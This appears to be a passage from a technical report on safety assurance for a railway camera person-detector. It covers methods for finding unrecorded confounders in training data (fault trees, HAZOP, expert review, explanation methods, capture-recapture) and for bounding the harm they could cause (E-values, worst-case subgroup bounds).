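The closest published work uses fault trees to find weaknesses in data other than confounders. ISO/PAS 8800 recommends safety analysis of a data set's requirements, design and implementation, and Abbaspour and colleagues discuss four methods for this in automated driving. Their fault tree analysis starts with a hazard and traces it to a deficiency in the data, such as a lack of pedestrian examples. They consider the method limited because analysts must define the hazard in advance and the tree becomes complex when the data cover many scenarios.

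The railway's problem is a combination of two things that are harmless separately, new cameras and staged scenes. It is not a gap, which is a lack of examples, because the railway has 5,000 images of people. The combination would be easy to overlook in a failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts go through a process step by step and ask how each step could fail. Neither delivering better cameras nor hiring actors is a failure. Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge that this method can miss interactions, and they recommend combining all four methods.

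Other researchers have extended fault trees to systems that contain machine learning. A component fault tree attaches a small tree to each part of a system and connects the parts at their inputs and outputs. *ArChes* (2021) explains that component fault trees can express exactly what ordinary fault trees can, and that analysts can convert one into the other. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, adds a kind of event called a deficiency, which combines a weakness in a component with a condition that triggers it.

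The railway's detector fits this description. Its weakness is that it relies on the sharpening signature, and the trigger is an old unit filming a person. Zeller says it is sometimes better to use separate events for the weakness and the trigger. This seems to be true of a confounder, because different people control the two. The developers can retrain the model, while the workshop decides which cameras go on which trains. The two events don't cover how the weakness arose, so the analysts would still have to add imbalance and trace underneath.

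Zeller tried the method on a small rover that detects obstacles with ultrasonic sensors and pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. The cut sets showed where safeguards were missing. Different experts can draw the trees for different components, so on the railway the workshop could draw the camera's tree. Zeller also presents the method as a way to assess obstacle detection in safe.trAIn, the German driverless-train project. Zeller had no way to assign probabilities to deficiencies and leaves this as an open problem.

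In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) convert a fault tree for an automated parking system into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables where each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Every event in the tree becomes a variable, and every gate becomes a table. They then add variables for the model's uncertainty, the quality of testing and the appropriateness of the data.

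Their measure of data appropriateness covers only completeness, calculated as the number of times that relevant scenarios occur in the data divided by the number of samples. Suppose the railway counts images from old units as a relevant scenario. If 5,000 of its 10,000 images come from old units, the measure is 0.5, the same as in balanced data. If the railway instead counts people filmed by old units, the measure is 0.05, compared with 0.25 in balanced data. The measure therefore reveals the problem only if somebody has already thought of that combination. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance say they could extend the network to relevance, accuracy and balance.

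### Using guide words to find more leaves

Analysts have to think of the causes that a fault tree organises. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) gives them more help with this. They divide a system into parts, list the parameters that describe each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". They then ask what each combination could mean and what would follow from it. Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP over fault trees for computer vision because it is feasible when analysts know little about a system at first, and because the guide words stimulate ideas.

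Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger modelled the path of information from light sources, through the air and off objects, to a camera and an algorithm. The model has seven parts and 52 parameters. They combined the parameters with 17 guide words to get 884 combinations. For example, "less" applied to the camera's exposure means that the exposure is too short, so dark areas of the image lose detail. Some combinations have several meanings, so the resulting public checklist has 947 entries. They report that the analysis took nine computer vision experts a year.

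Six experts then used the checklist for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the images from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant and 552 not applicable. They could not decide about the other 106 from the existing test data, because they needed more background knowledge. Unrecorded confounders raise the same difficulty, since nobody can read the workshop's log from a picture. The experts looked for the 289 relevant entries in three widely used test collections:

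| Test collection | Entries found | Share of the relevant entries |
|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 76 | 26% |

All three datasets lacked many effects of the sensor, the air and multiple light sources. KITTI had the best coverage, probably because it is the largest and shows real streets, where the researchers had the least control over conditions.

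To test whether the entries mattered, Zendel and colleagues outlined the affected areas in the images and measured the errors of six stereo algorithms there. The error rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole images, and about 1.6 times on average. Boxes of the same size in random positions had error rates similar to the whole images, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. The KITTI results were more erratic because much of the reference data was missing.

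Experts with guide words can therefore find conditions that make a task harder, but these conditions are not necessarily confounders. A short exposure is a hazard in CV-HAZOP wherever it occurs, because it destroys information, but it is a confounder only if it occurs more often with one label than the other. In that case, it can make the project's images easier to classify. The comparison of error rates would not reveal the confounder, since a model that relies on it makes fewer errors on most of the test data.

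The railway could adapt the method to look for differences between images with people and images without. It would apply the seven basic guide words to each of the seven stages of its pipeline, giving 49 prompts, which a team could work through in a few meetings. For "other than" applied to hardware, the team would check whether the two kinds of image came from different equipment. For "part of" applied to filtering, it would check whether staff kept all the images of one kind but only some of the other. The team would add each plausible difference to the fault tree as a leaf.

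Nobody has measured how many confounders such a session would find. The evidence from stereo vision supports only the claim that structured prompts produce a long list of relevant conditions. The railway could test the adapted method by giving the team a data set with known confounders and the records of how it was made.

### Weaknesses of the tree

Different analysts will draw different trees. A team of machine-learning engineers might divide preprocessing into ten leaves and write only "camera model" under hardware. If old and new units share a model name, the team would tick that leaf and miss any differences between them. Someone from the workshop would be more likely to ask about units, firmware and lenses. Expert review can make the tree depend less on who draws it, and comparing independently made lists gives some idea of how many leaves are missing.

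The tree cannot show that its list of causes is complete. The analysts chose the seven stages and may have missed one. For example, if the staged images reached the office over a mobile connection that compressed them further, the difference would belong to a transfer stage that the tree lacks. The analysts could add a leaf called "other difference" under each OR gate, but they could not test it.

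A tree with one leaf per variable also misses variables that confound only in combination, such as time of day and direction in the earlier example of northbound and southbound trains. The analysts would mark both leaves as harmless. To catch this confounder, they would have to list the direction of the shadows as a separate variable.

The tree's gates allow only "yes" or "no", but imbalance is a matter of degree, so the railway has to choose a threshold below which it treats a leaf as balanced. That threshold depends on how strong an association must be before the model learns it, which the railway would have to find out by experiment.

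Engineers often use a fault tree to calculate the probability of the top event. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, warn that this calculation assumes the tree's leaves are independent. The four conditions for a confounder are not independent, since relying on a variable does not help a model unless the variable is imbalanced and leaves a trace.

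Suppose that, for some variable, imbalance has a probability of 20%, trace 50% and change 50%, and that the three are independent. Suppose also that the model relies on the variable 60% of the time when imbalance and trace both hold, and never otherwise. The overall probability of reliance is then 6%. Multiplying this 6% by the other three probabilities gives 0.3% for the top event, but the correct answer is 3%.

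Gansch and colleagues propose causal Bayesian networks instead, which can represent such dependencies and allow more than two values for each variable. They compare the two approaches on a perception system with two sensors, using realistic but invented numbers. The fault tree treats occlusion, where one object hides another, as independent of everything else. In the network, occlusion depends on traffic density and object size, which makes the system's failure rate about 30% more sensitive to occlusion.

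A correlation can also lead to the wrong repair. In another of the paper's invented examples, a camera misses 5.5% of objects. It does better in bright scenes, mainly because snow makes scenes dark and objects hard to detect. Brightening the images because of that correlation raises the miss rate to 5.66%, while a change based on the causal effect of brightness lowers it to 5.39%. The differences are small, but the railway could make the same mistake if it adjusted train speed because the detector missed more people on slow trains, when those trains tended to carry old cameras.

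A better network does not provide the missing probabilities. Gansch and colleagues prefer to let experts draw the structure and to learn the probabilities from data, because experts' probability estimates are prone to bias. An unrecorded variable has no data to learn from until somebody recovers the column, and by then the railway can measure the imbalance directly. It is safer to use the tree as a list of questions and assign no probabilities to its leaves.

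## What expert review adds and how to estimate what it missed

A fault tree contains only the causes its authors thought of, so reviewers who know different things about the data can add to it. If two groups review the data separately, the overlap between their lists of confounders gives a rough estimate of how many both groups missed.

The railway can give reviewers four kinds of material, each of which needs different expertise:

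| Material | Who should examine it | What they might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Collection protocol and logs | The film crew and the workshop technician | The staged sessions used new camera units. |
| Raw image files | A train driver and an imaging specialist | Safety staff stand beside the track only when actors are on it. |
| Explanations of the model's outputs | A machine-learning engineer together with a driver | The detector responds to warning jackets. |
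| List of candidate confounders | Someone who did not help to write it | The list has "camera model" but not "camera unit". |

The people who collected the data are the hardest reviewers to replace, because only they know where they departed from the written protocol.

### Two procedures from surgery

*Robust Machine Learning in Critical Care* (Staron, Odenstedt Hergès et al., 2021) describes a review in which software engineers worked inside a hospital. The team wanted a model to recognise events during surgery on the carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Clamping this artery may change the patient's heart rhythm, and the engineers hoped to detect that change. By asking about the procedure, they learned that anaesthetists raise the patient's blood pressure to keep blood flowing to the brain. The model might therefore have learned to recognise the anaesthetist's response instead of the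 clamping.

Their procedure for finding confounders has four parts:

- Draw summary charts that show which signals matter most to the model, so that physicians and engineers can discuss them together.
- Draw detailed charts for each patient, so that the team can trace odd data points to their source.
- Go through one patient's entire operation with the whole team.
- For each confounder, decide whether to deal with it in the analysis or by changing what people do in the operating room.

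They also recommend recording as many events as possible during an operation, because it is easier to remove events later than to find missing ones.

The railway could trace one staged session and one routine run from the depot to the finished image file, with the driver, the technician and the labelling staff present. At the camera step, the technician would probably mention that the two trains carried different camera units.

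Staron and colleagues report that identifying confounders, cleaning the data and using statistics raised model accuracy from 0.61 to 0.82. This rise is weak evidence that the review removed confounders. The 0.61 came from one patient and a list of events that the team later halved. Accuracy also rose after they added the period after surgery as an event. Moreover, removing a confounder often lowers test accuracy, because the model loses a cue that worked on the test data.

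*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist from a larger group of 92 experts in surgery, computer vision and data science. The group used a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions individually, receive feedback on the group's answers and then answer again. Over six rounds, they agreed on 18 pitfalls in testing AI on surgical videos and 124 practices for dealing with them.

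One pitfall is a spurious correlation in the data. In one example, a program is trained to detect bleeding from videos in which suction devices appear only when a patient bleeds. It learns to detect the device instead and fails when surgeons use suction for another reason. An engineer looking at these videos would see nothing wrong, but a surgeon would know that suction has other uses.

For a different pitfall, unrepresentative data, the checklist gives six sources of variation. The railway could turn each into a comparison between its staged scenes and its routine runs:

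| Source of variation in surgery | Question for the railway |
|---|---|
| Patient | Do the staged scenes show cleaner or straighter track? |
| Surgical team | Do different drivers run the staged sessions? |
| Devices and software versions | Do the staged sessions use different camera units or firmware? |
| Image acquisition | Do resolution, frame rate or camera angle differ? |
| Hospital and region | Do the trains come from different depots? |
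| Timing and workflow | Does the crew clean the lens just before a staged session? |

The rewording matters because the original items concern coverage, and the railway's data already cover both types of camera unit.

Reinke and colleagues also point out that developers often fail to document how the recording hardware alters the data, for example through compression or automatic enhancement. The new cameras' sharpening is one example. Outside reviewers seldom have enough information to notice it. Of 46 surgical AI papers from a 2023 conference, only one gave enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

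The 124 practices are ones that experts agreed on, and nobody has measured how many confounders a team finds by following them. Reinke and colleagues say they did not intend the collection as an exhaustive checklist.

### Whether explanations reveal an unknown confounder

Reviewers can also look at explanations of the model's outputs, such as a heatmap of the image areas that influenced a prediction. The main test of whether this helps is *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022).

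The researchers used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a model could learn to recognise the class by this artifact.

To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took artifact-free images that the model assigned to other classes and added the artifact to them. If more than 85% of these images switched to the artifact's class, they counted the model as having learned the shortcut. They counted a model as clean if, for each of the three artifacts, fewer than 10% of images switched to any class.

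They then tested three families of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces heatmaps. They tested four methods.
- Concept activation measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the user supplies through example images, such as a wrist bone or a hospital tag.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

For the heatmaps, they measured similarity on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods and three image collections.

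| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's heatmap of an image with the artifact, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the artifact | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Shortcut and clean models' heatmaps of the same ordinary image | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| Shortcut and clean models' heatmaps of the same image with the artifact | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

The top row shows that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a visible tag if the reviewer already suspects the tag and chooses an image that contains it. They are much worse at showing reliance on blur. The railway's sharpening signature is faint and spread over a large area, so it is more like the blur than the tag.

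The middle row represents a reviewer who does not know about the artifact and happens to look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this reviewer. The two models' heatmaps did differ, since their similarity was only weak for three of the four methods. But a reviewer normally has no clean version of the model to compare with, and would not know what a difference meant.

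The heatmaps also caused false alarms. When the researchers gave a clean model an image with a tag, the similarity between its heatmap and the ideal "tag only" heatmap was 0.41 to 0.81. A reviewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model relied on the tag.

Concept activation raised fewer false alarms. It revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it did not reveal reliance on the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between shortcut and clean models. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

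Training-point ranking worked only if the reviewer started from an image with the artifact. The top-ranked training images then tended to contain it too.

### The blinded user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heatmaps came from a method called SmoothGrad, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings:

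| Explanation | Clean model, uninformed | Clean model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the shortcut model only when they knew about possible spurious signals and could use concept activation to test for them. Without that knowledge, their median rating of the model was 3 with every type of explanation.

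Explanations lowered uninformed participants' rating of the shortcut model by one point, a statistically significant difference. With heatmaps or concept activation, they still rated the clean model at 4. But the shortcut model's rating of 3 is neutral, and a reviewer who feels neutral about a detector has little reason to search the workshop's records.

The study is a limited test of expert review. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. It also tested explanations on their own, without the people and records that helped Staron and colleagues. It shows that a railway should not rely on heatmaps to find the camera signature, but it gives no evidence about what the technician would have noticed.

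### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain useful information even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human reviewer with a classifier trained to tell whether an explanation came from a shortcut model or a clean one.

For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), the researchers trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean models on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

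| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier could recognise a shortcut model almost perfectly from heatmaps of images that did not contain the artifact or belong to the artifact's class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person to the shortcut.

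They also criticise the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used for ordinary images. They constructed ideal heatmaps that pointed clearly to the shortcut, and others that were pure noise. Both scored 0.99 or higher on that measure, although the classifier's accuracy was 0.82 with the ideal heatmaps and 0.51 with the noise. A high similarity therefore does not prove that the heatmaps contain no information about the shortcut.

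This reply is convincing about the measure but less useful for unrecorded confounders. The classifier was trained on 70 models that relied on the same artifact it was later used to detect. To train such a classifier for the sharpening signature, the railway would already have to know about the signature. A more relevant test would train the classifier on many artifacts and then try it on one not included in its training.

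Nobody appears to have repeated the blinded user study on a similar scale since 2022. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) includes six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked a model's concepts as spurious. That task is easier, because users see a list of concepts and only have to recognise the spurious ones. One of the two image sets was Waterbirds, whose confounder many such students will know.

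Other recent work tests explanations without testing reviewers. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, and the paper argues that they would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it. In the example shown, however, the explanation of a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some weight, so a developer might wrongly suspect that model too. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* uses an AI model to do part of the reviewer's work, and predicts that such a system will detect subtler confounders as audio-language models improve.

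Explanations are currently more useful for checking a suspicion than for forming one. If the technician suggests the detector may respond to warning jackets, an engineer can choose images with jackets and see whether the heatmaps for "person" highlight the jackets.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Reviewers can also estimate how much they have overlooked. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it.

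Suppose the railway asks two teams to list possible confounders without talking to each other. Team A lists 20, team B lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B therefore found 10 of team A's 20, or half. If team B also found half of all the confounders, its list of 15 implies a total of 30:

total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different confounders, so about 5 are missing.

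The railway must keep the lists separate until somebody has counted the overlap, because a merged list of 25 would contain no information about what is missing. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method requires the number of defects that only the first inspector found, that only the second found, and that both found. Here these numbers are 10, 5 and 10.

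Numbers this small make the estimate rough. If there were 30 confounders and the teams worked independently, the overlap would be from 8 to 12 about 95% of the time. The estimated number of missing confounders would then range from 2, for an overlap of 12, to 10 or 11, for an overlap of 8.

The teams also need rules for counting. If team A writes "camera" and team B writes "firmware", someone must decide whether these are the same item, and that decision changes the overlap. Many candidates will turn out to be harmless. To estimate the number of real confounders, the railway should apply the formula only to candidates that prove to be imbalanced and leave a trace, so there will be even fewer items to count.

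### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every confounder is equally easy to find. The second assumption is clearly false, since anyone might think of the weather but few people would think of image sharpening.

Suppose there are 40 confounders, 20 easy to find and 20 hard. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team lists 18, with 13 on both lists. The formula gives a total of 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Together the teams have found 23, so they would conclude that 2 are missing when the true number is 17. Because both teams find mostly the easy ones, their lists overlap heavily and the search looks nearly complete.

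Shared training has a similar effect. Two teams of machine-learning engineers will tend to think of the same confounders, such as lighting and motion blur, and overlook the same ones. Shared documents can hide a confounder from both teams. If the protocol they work from does not mention the camera units, neither team has a realistic chance of listing them. Ten more such confounders would not change either list or the estimate of 30.

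The estimate can also be too high. If team A consists of workshop staff and team B of machine-learning engineers, each may concentrate on what it knows. If their lists of 20 and 15 confounders had only 2 in common, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 2 = 150. The low overlap would reflect the division of expertise more than the number of missing confounders.

Giving the teams different expertise therefore helps them find more confounders but distorts the estimate of how many they missed. A reasonable compromise is to put a driver, an engineer and someone from the workshop on each team, and let each team request its own records and interview different crew members. By the end of their pilot study, Staron and colleagues found it virtually impossible to add new members without significant training. A second team would need the same preparation, which could be expensive.

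A Delphi process is unsuitable for the estimate once feedback has begun. Reinke and colleagues reached 98% agreement on their list of pitfalls, but the experts had spent several rounds refining a shared list, so the figure measures consensus rather than independent discovery. A railway that uses a Delphi process should collect each expert's own list before anyone sees the others' suggestions.

### Evidence from software inspection

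For software inspection, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) reports that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. A railway with eight reviewers might therefore do better with four lists made by pairs than with two lists made by teams of four. The paper also reports that capture-recapture has been more accurate than fitting a curve to the defects found so far.

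More lists also allow weaker assumptions. Two lists provide three counts, which are just enough to estimate the total and each team's success rate, leaving no data to check whether some confounders are harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four types of capture-recapture model, which differ in whether all defects are equally easy to detect and whether all testers are equally able. It cites a systematic review that found three estimators most effective in software engineering, two of which allow for defects that differ in difficulty.

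These results concern software defects, which a programmer can usually confirm by reading the document or running the code. Nobody appears to have tested capture-recapture on confounders. Figures for how far separate hazard-analysis teams agree would not show whether it works, because teams can agree closely when they all miss the same things. The railway could check the estimate with planted confounders. If the estimate from the overlap was 2 missing confounders but the teams had missed 10, the railway would know not to trust a similar estimate for its own data.

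The estimate is more useful as a reason to continue the search than as a reason to stop. If mixed teams find few of the same confounders, they have probably missed many, but if they find mostly the same ones, they may have found nearly all of them or only the easy ones. A safety case should therefore report each team's list, its members and the records it used, along with the estimate. The estimate also counts every confounder equally, so if it is "about 5 missing", all five could be harmless, or one could make the detector miss everybody on the track.

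## Bounding the harm from a confounder nobody has named

Even with an estimate that five confounders are missing, the railway doesn't know how much harm they could do. To make the harm claim, the engineers need an upper bound on the failure rate that holds whatever the missing variables are. They could borrow a method from epidemiology, dataset auditing or the statistics of worst-case groups.

Suppose the railway has retrained its detector, which now misses 20 (2%) of the 1,000 test images that show a person. Old camera units took 100 of the 1,000 images, but nobody recorded which ones.

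### How strong a hidden variable would have to be

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong an unmeasured variable would have to be to overturn their result. VanderWeele, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduces a measure of this called the E-value. Suppose a treatment and an outcome are linked, and an unmeasured confounder is associated equally strongly with both. The E-value is the weakest such association that could explain the whole link. Its scale is the risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another:

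E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the observed risk ratio after adjustment for the measured variables. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) repeats an example in which formula-fed babies died of respiratory disease 3.9 times as often as breastfed ones, so the E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9), or 7.26. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 7.26 times as common among formula-fed babies and multiplied the risk of death by 7.26. If either number were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

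The formula comes from an inequality that Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved for confounders of any type or number. They define a bounding factor:

B = (R₁ × R₂) / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

R₁ is the largest factor by which the exposure makes any value of the confounder more common. R₂ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest risk of the outcome across the confounder's values. The true risk ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by B. The E-value is the value that R₁ and R₂ take when they are equal and B equals the observed ratio.

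Ding and VanderWeele explain that "without assumptions" in their title applies only to stating how strong a confounder must be to explain a result. To state that confounding changes the result by at most some amount, a researcher has to assume values for R₁ and R₂.

### Applying sensitivity analysis to an error rate

The railway worries that a good test result will not carry over to service. Although a safety case has no treatment effect to explain away, the same inequality applies if the "exposure" is being in service instead of in the test and the outcome is a missed person. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that this kind of analysis works best for outcomes with two values, such as a hit or a miss.

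The engineers have to assume that, for each value of the hidden variable, the detector's miss rate is the same in service as in the test. The miss rate in service is then at most the test miss rate multiplied by B. R₁ is now the largest factor by which any value of the variable becomes more common in service, and R₂ is the highest miss rate across its values divided by the lowest. For a test miss rate of 2%, the limits are:

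| | R₂ = 2 | R₂ = 5 | R₂ = 10 | R₂ unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ = 2 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4% |
| R₁ = 5 | 3.3% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 10% |
| R₁ = 10 | 3.6% | 7.1% | 10.5% | 20% |

Suppose the detector misses 1% of people filmed by new units and 11% of those filmed by old ones, for an average of 2% over the test images. If the whole fleet switches to old units, old units become 10 times as common as in the test, so R₁ is 10 and R₂ is 11. B is then 5.5 and the limit is 11%, which is exactly the miss rate the fleet would have.

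The calculation can also run backwards. The earlier argument fragment allowed the detector to miss 15% of people, which is 7.5 times the miss rate measured in testing. The E-value for a ratio of 7.5 is 14.5. If both ratios are equal, a hidden condition would have to be 14.5 times as common in service as in testing and have 14.5 times the miss rate to break the claim.

Whether 14.5 is reassuring depends on which hidden conditions are plausible, which the formula doesn't measure. It always returns a larger number than the ratio put into it. For example, *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives an E-value of 1.43 for a risk ratio of only 1.1. An epidemiologist can compare an E-value with the known effects of smoking or poverty. The railway has no such reference points, and a shortcut can have extreme effects. A detector that relies entirely on the camera signature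 finds everyone filmed by new units and nobody filmed by old ones, so R₂ has no upper limit. The workshop can also change R₁ overnight by fitting different cameras.

*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) replaces the threshold with a probability. It divides the observed risk ratio by an unknown distortion, which it gives a probability distribution. The paper treats the E-value, 7.26 in the example of the babies, as the distortion needed to remove the whole effect. But by its own equation, a distortion equal to the observed ratio of 3.9 would be enough. Even with the right threshold, the railway would have to choose the distribution without data on the unrecorded variable.

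### A recent grid of confounding strengths

A less ambitious approach is to repeat an analysis with hidden confounders of several strengths and report every result. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, preprint, September 2026) does this for discrimination in lending. A lender first publishes a diagram of which variables affect which others and marks the causal paths that must not influence a decision. The Causal Harm Rate is the share of applicants who would get a different decision if their gender were changed and the change could act only through the forbidden paths.

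Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated 10,000 loan applicants, using public totals from the Palestine Monetary Authority to make the population realistic. When they built direct discrimination into the data, the harm rate was 43%, above their compliance limit of 5%. They then added a hidden confounder with two values and a strength of 0, 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, refitted the model each time and estimated the rate again. At the greatest strength, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was still about 21%. On a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, the estimate was 20.4% and the lower end of the interval never fell below 17.2%.

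The grid supports a finding of harm because the rate stays above the limit. A safety case instead needs a finding of safety that survives confounding, so the railway would have to look at the upper end of each interval and justify where the grid stops. Kareem and Çeliktaş do not relate a strength of 1.5 to any real variable, so a reader cannot judge whether a strength of 3 would be implausible.

The result also depends on the diagram. Leaving out the arrow from gender to the decision reduced the measured harm from 43% to 1.2%, the same as in the simulation without discrimination. A grid that varies the strength of one hidden variable cannot reveal a path missing from the diagram.

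### Measuring the damage from an artificial confounder

The railway can also measure what a confounder of a given strength does to its own detector. Drenkow and colleagues offer this as an optional calibration step in G-AUDIT, in order to translate utility, which measures how much an attribute reveals about the label, into a loss of performance:

1. Insert an artifact that a model can always detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. At first, make it match the label in every sample.
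2. Reverse the artifact in a random selection of fewer than half of the samples, which lowers its utility.
3. Train a model at each level of utility.
4. Test each model on data with the same association, and again on data in which the artifact always accompanies the wrong label. The difference in performance is the loss.

This procedure produced the worst-case AUC drop of about 0.2 mentioned earlier for the ISIC 2019 skin images. Some attributes in the intensive-care records had utilities corresponding to a similar loss. The method also works for text and tables, where the artifact can be an added word or column.

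Drenkow and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound. Because the artifact is fully detectable and its association reverses completely, a real attribute with the same utility should normally do less damage. But they measured the loss on particular models, averaged over three splits of the data, and did not prove that it is a maximum. Another network might rely on the artifact more heavily. Several weak confounders could also together reveal more about the label than any one of them alone.

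A further problem is that the railway's data already contain a confounder, the camera signature. A detector trained on watermarked images could learn both the watermark and the signature. Reversing only the watermark would leave the signature available, so the measured loss might be too small.

The auditor reads the loss for a recorded attribute from the curve at that attribute's utility. The utility of an unrecorded variable is unknown, so the variable could lie anywhere on the curve, from no association to a perfect match.

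The engineers can still use the curve to find how strong a confounder would have to be to be dangerous. They would measure the share of people the detector misses at its chosen threshold, which AUC does not give. Suppose this miss rate stays below 15% until the watermark matches the label in 70% of the images, a utility of 0.12 bits. A confounder would then probably need at least that utility to break the claim. The railway could plant confounders of this strength in the blinded search described earlier and measure how many its team finds. The calibration would help to set the difficulty of the search but would not itself limit the harm.

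### The worst-case subgroup bound

A simple count gives a limit that does not depend on how the confounder works. Suppose the test contains n images with a person and the detector misses a share e of them. A group that makes up a share a of the images contains a × n of them. The number of misses in that group cannot exceed the total number of misses, e × n, or the size of the group, a × n. Dividing both by the size of the group gives:

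miss rate in the group ≤ min(1, e/a)

In the railway's test, all 20 misses could be among the 100 images from old units, so the detector may miss up to 20% of people filmed by old units. The detector that used only the camera signature missed 10% of people overall, and the bound for old units was then 100%, which was also the true rate. With the new miss rate of 2%, the limits are:

| Share of the test images with people | Highest possible miss rate |
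|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% or less | 100% |

The bound covers old cameras, dark clothing, a dirty lens and every other condition with the stated share, including conditions nobody has identified. It agrees with the last column of the sensitivity table, where R₂ is unlimited. For example, a condition that covers 10% of the test and all of service is 10 times as common in service, and both methods give 20%.

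The bound is pessimistic because it allows for a group that contains every miss, and a real condition will seldom match the detector's mistakes so closely.

### Worst-case subpopulations

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study a more general form of the problem. They choose a set of attributes, Z, and a minimum share, α, and find the highest average loss in any group defined by those attributes that makes up at least α of the population. This equals the average expected loss over the worst α of the population, a quantity investors call conditional value-at-risk.

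The choice of Z determines how cautious the result is. If Z contains only weather and time of day, a test can average the misses within each combination, which usually makes the worst case milder. But that worst case covers only groups that differ in weather or time of day. Li and colleagues' most conservative choice is to let Z include the whole input and its label. Each image then counts separately as a hit or a miss, and the formula reduces to min(1, e/α). The railway needs this version because a narrower Z would leave out the camera.

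Li and colleagues also allow Z to be an image, and use a second network to predict the first network's error from that image. If the second network failed to detect the sharpening, it would predict similar errors for old and new units, and the estimated worst case would be too low.

They suggest setting α to the size of a real group that the model must serve. In their example of a model that sets blood thinner doses, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older makes up 5% of the data, so they use 5%. Developers can also fix the highest acceptable loss and calculate the smallest group size for which the model meets it. For the railway, a 15% limit and a 2% miss rate give a minimum group size of 0.02/0.15, or 13.3%. The old camera units make up only 10%, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

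### Allowing for sampling error

The limit of 20% applies only to the 1,000 test images. To make a claim about the population those images came from, the railway has to allow for chance. With 20 misses in 1,000 independent images, the engineers can be 95% confident that the underlying miss rate is at most about 2.9%. A condition that covers 10% of that population then has a miss rate of at most about 29%. The 95% confidence applies to all such conditions at once, because the engineers estimated only the overall rate.

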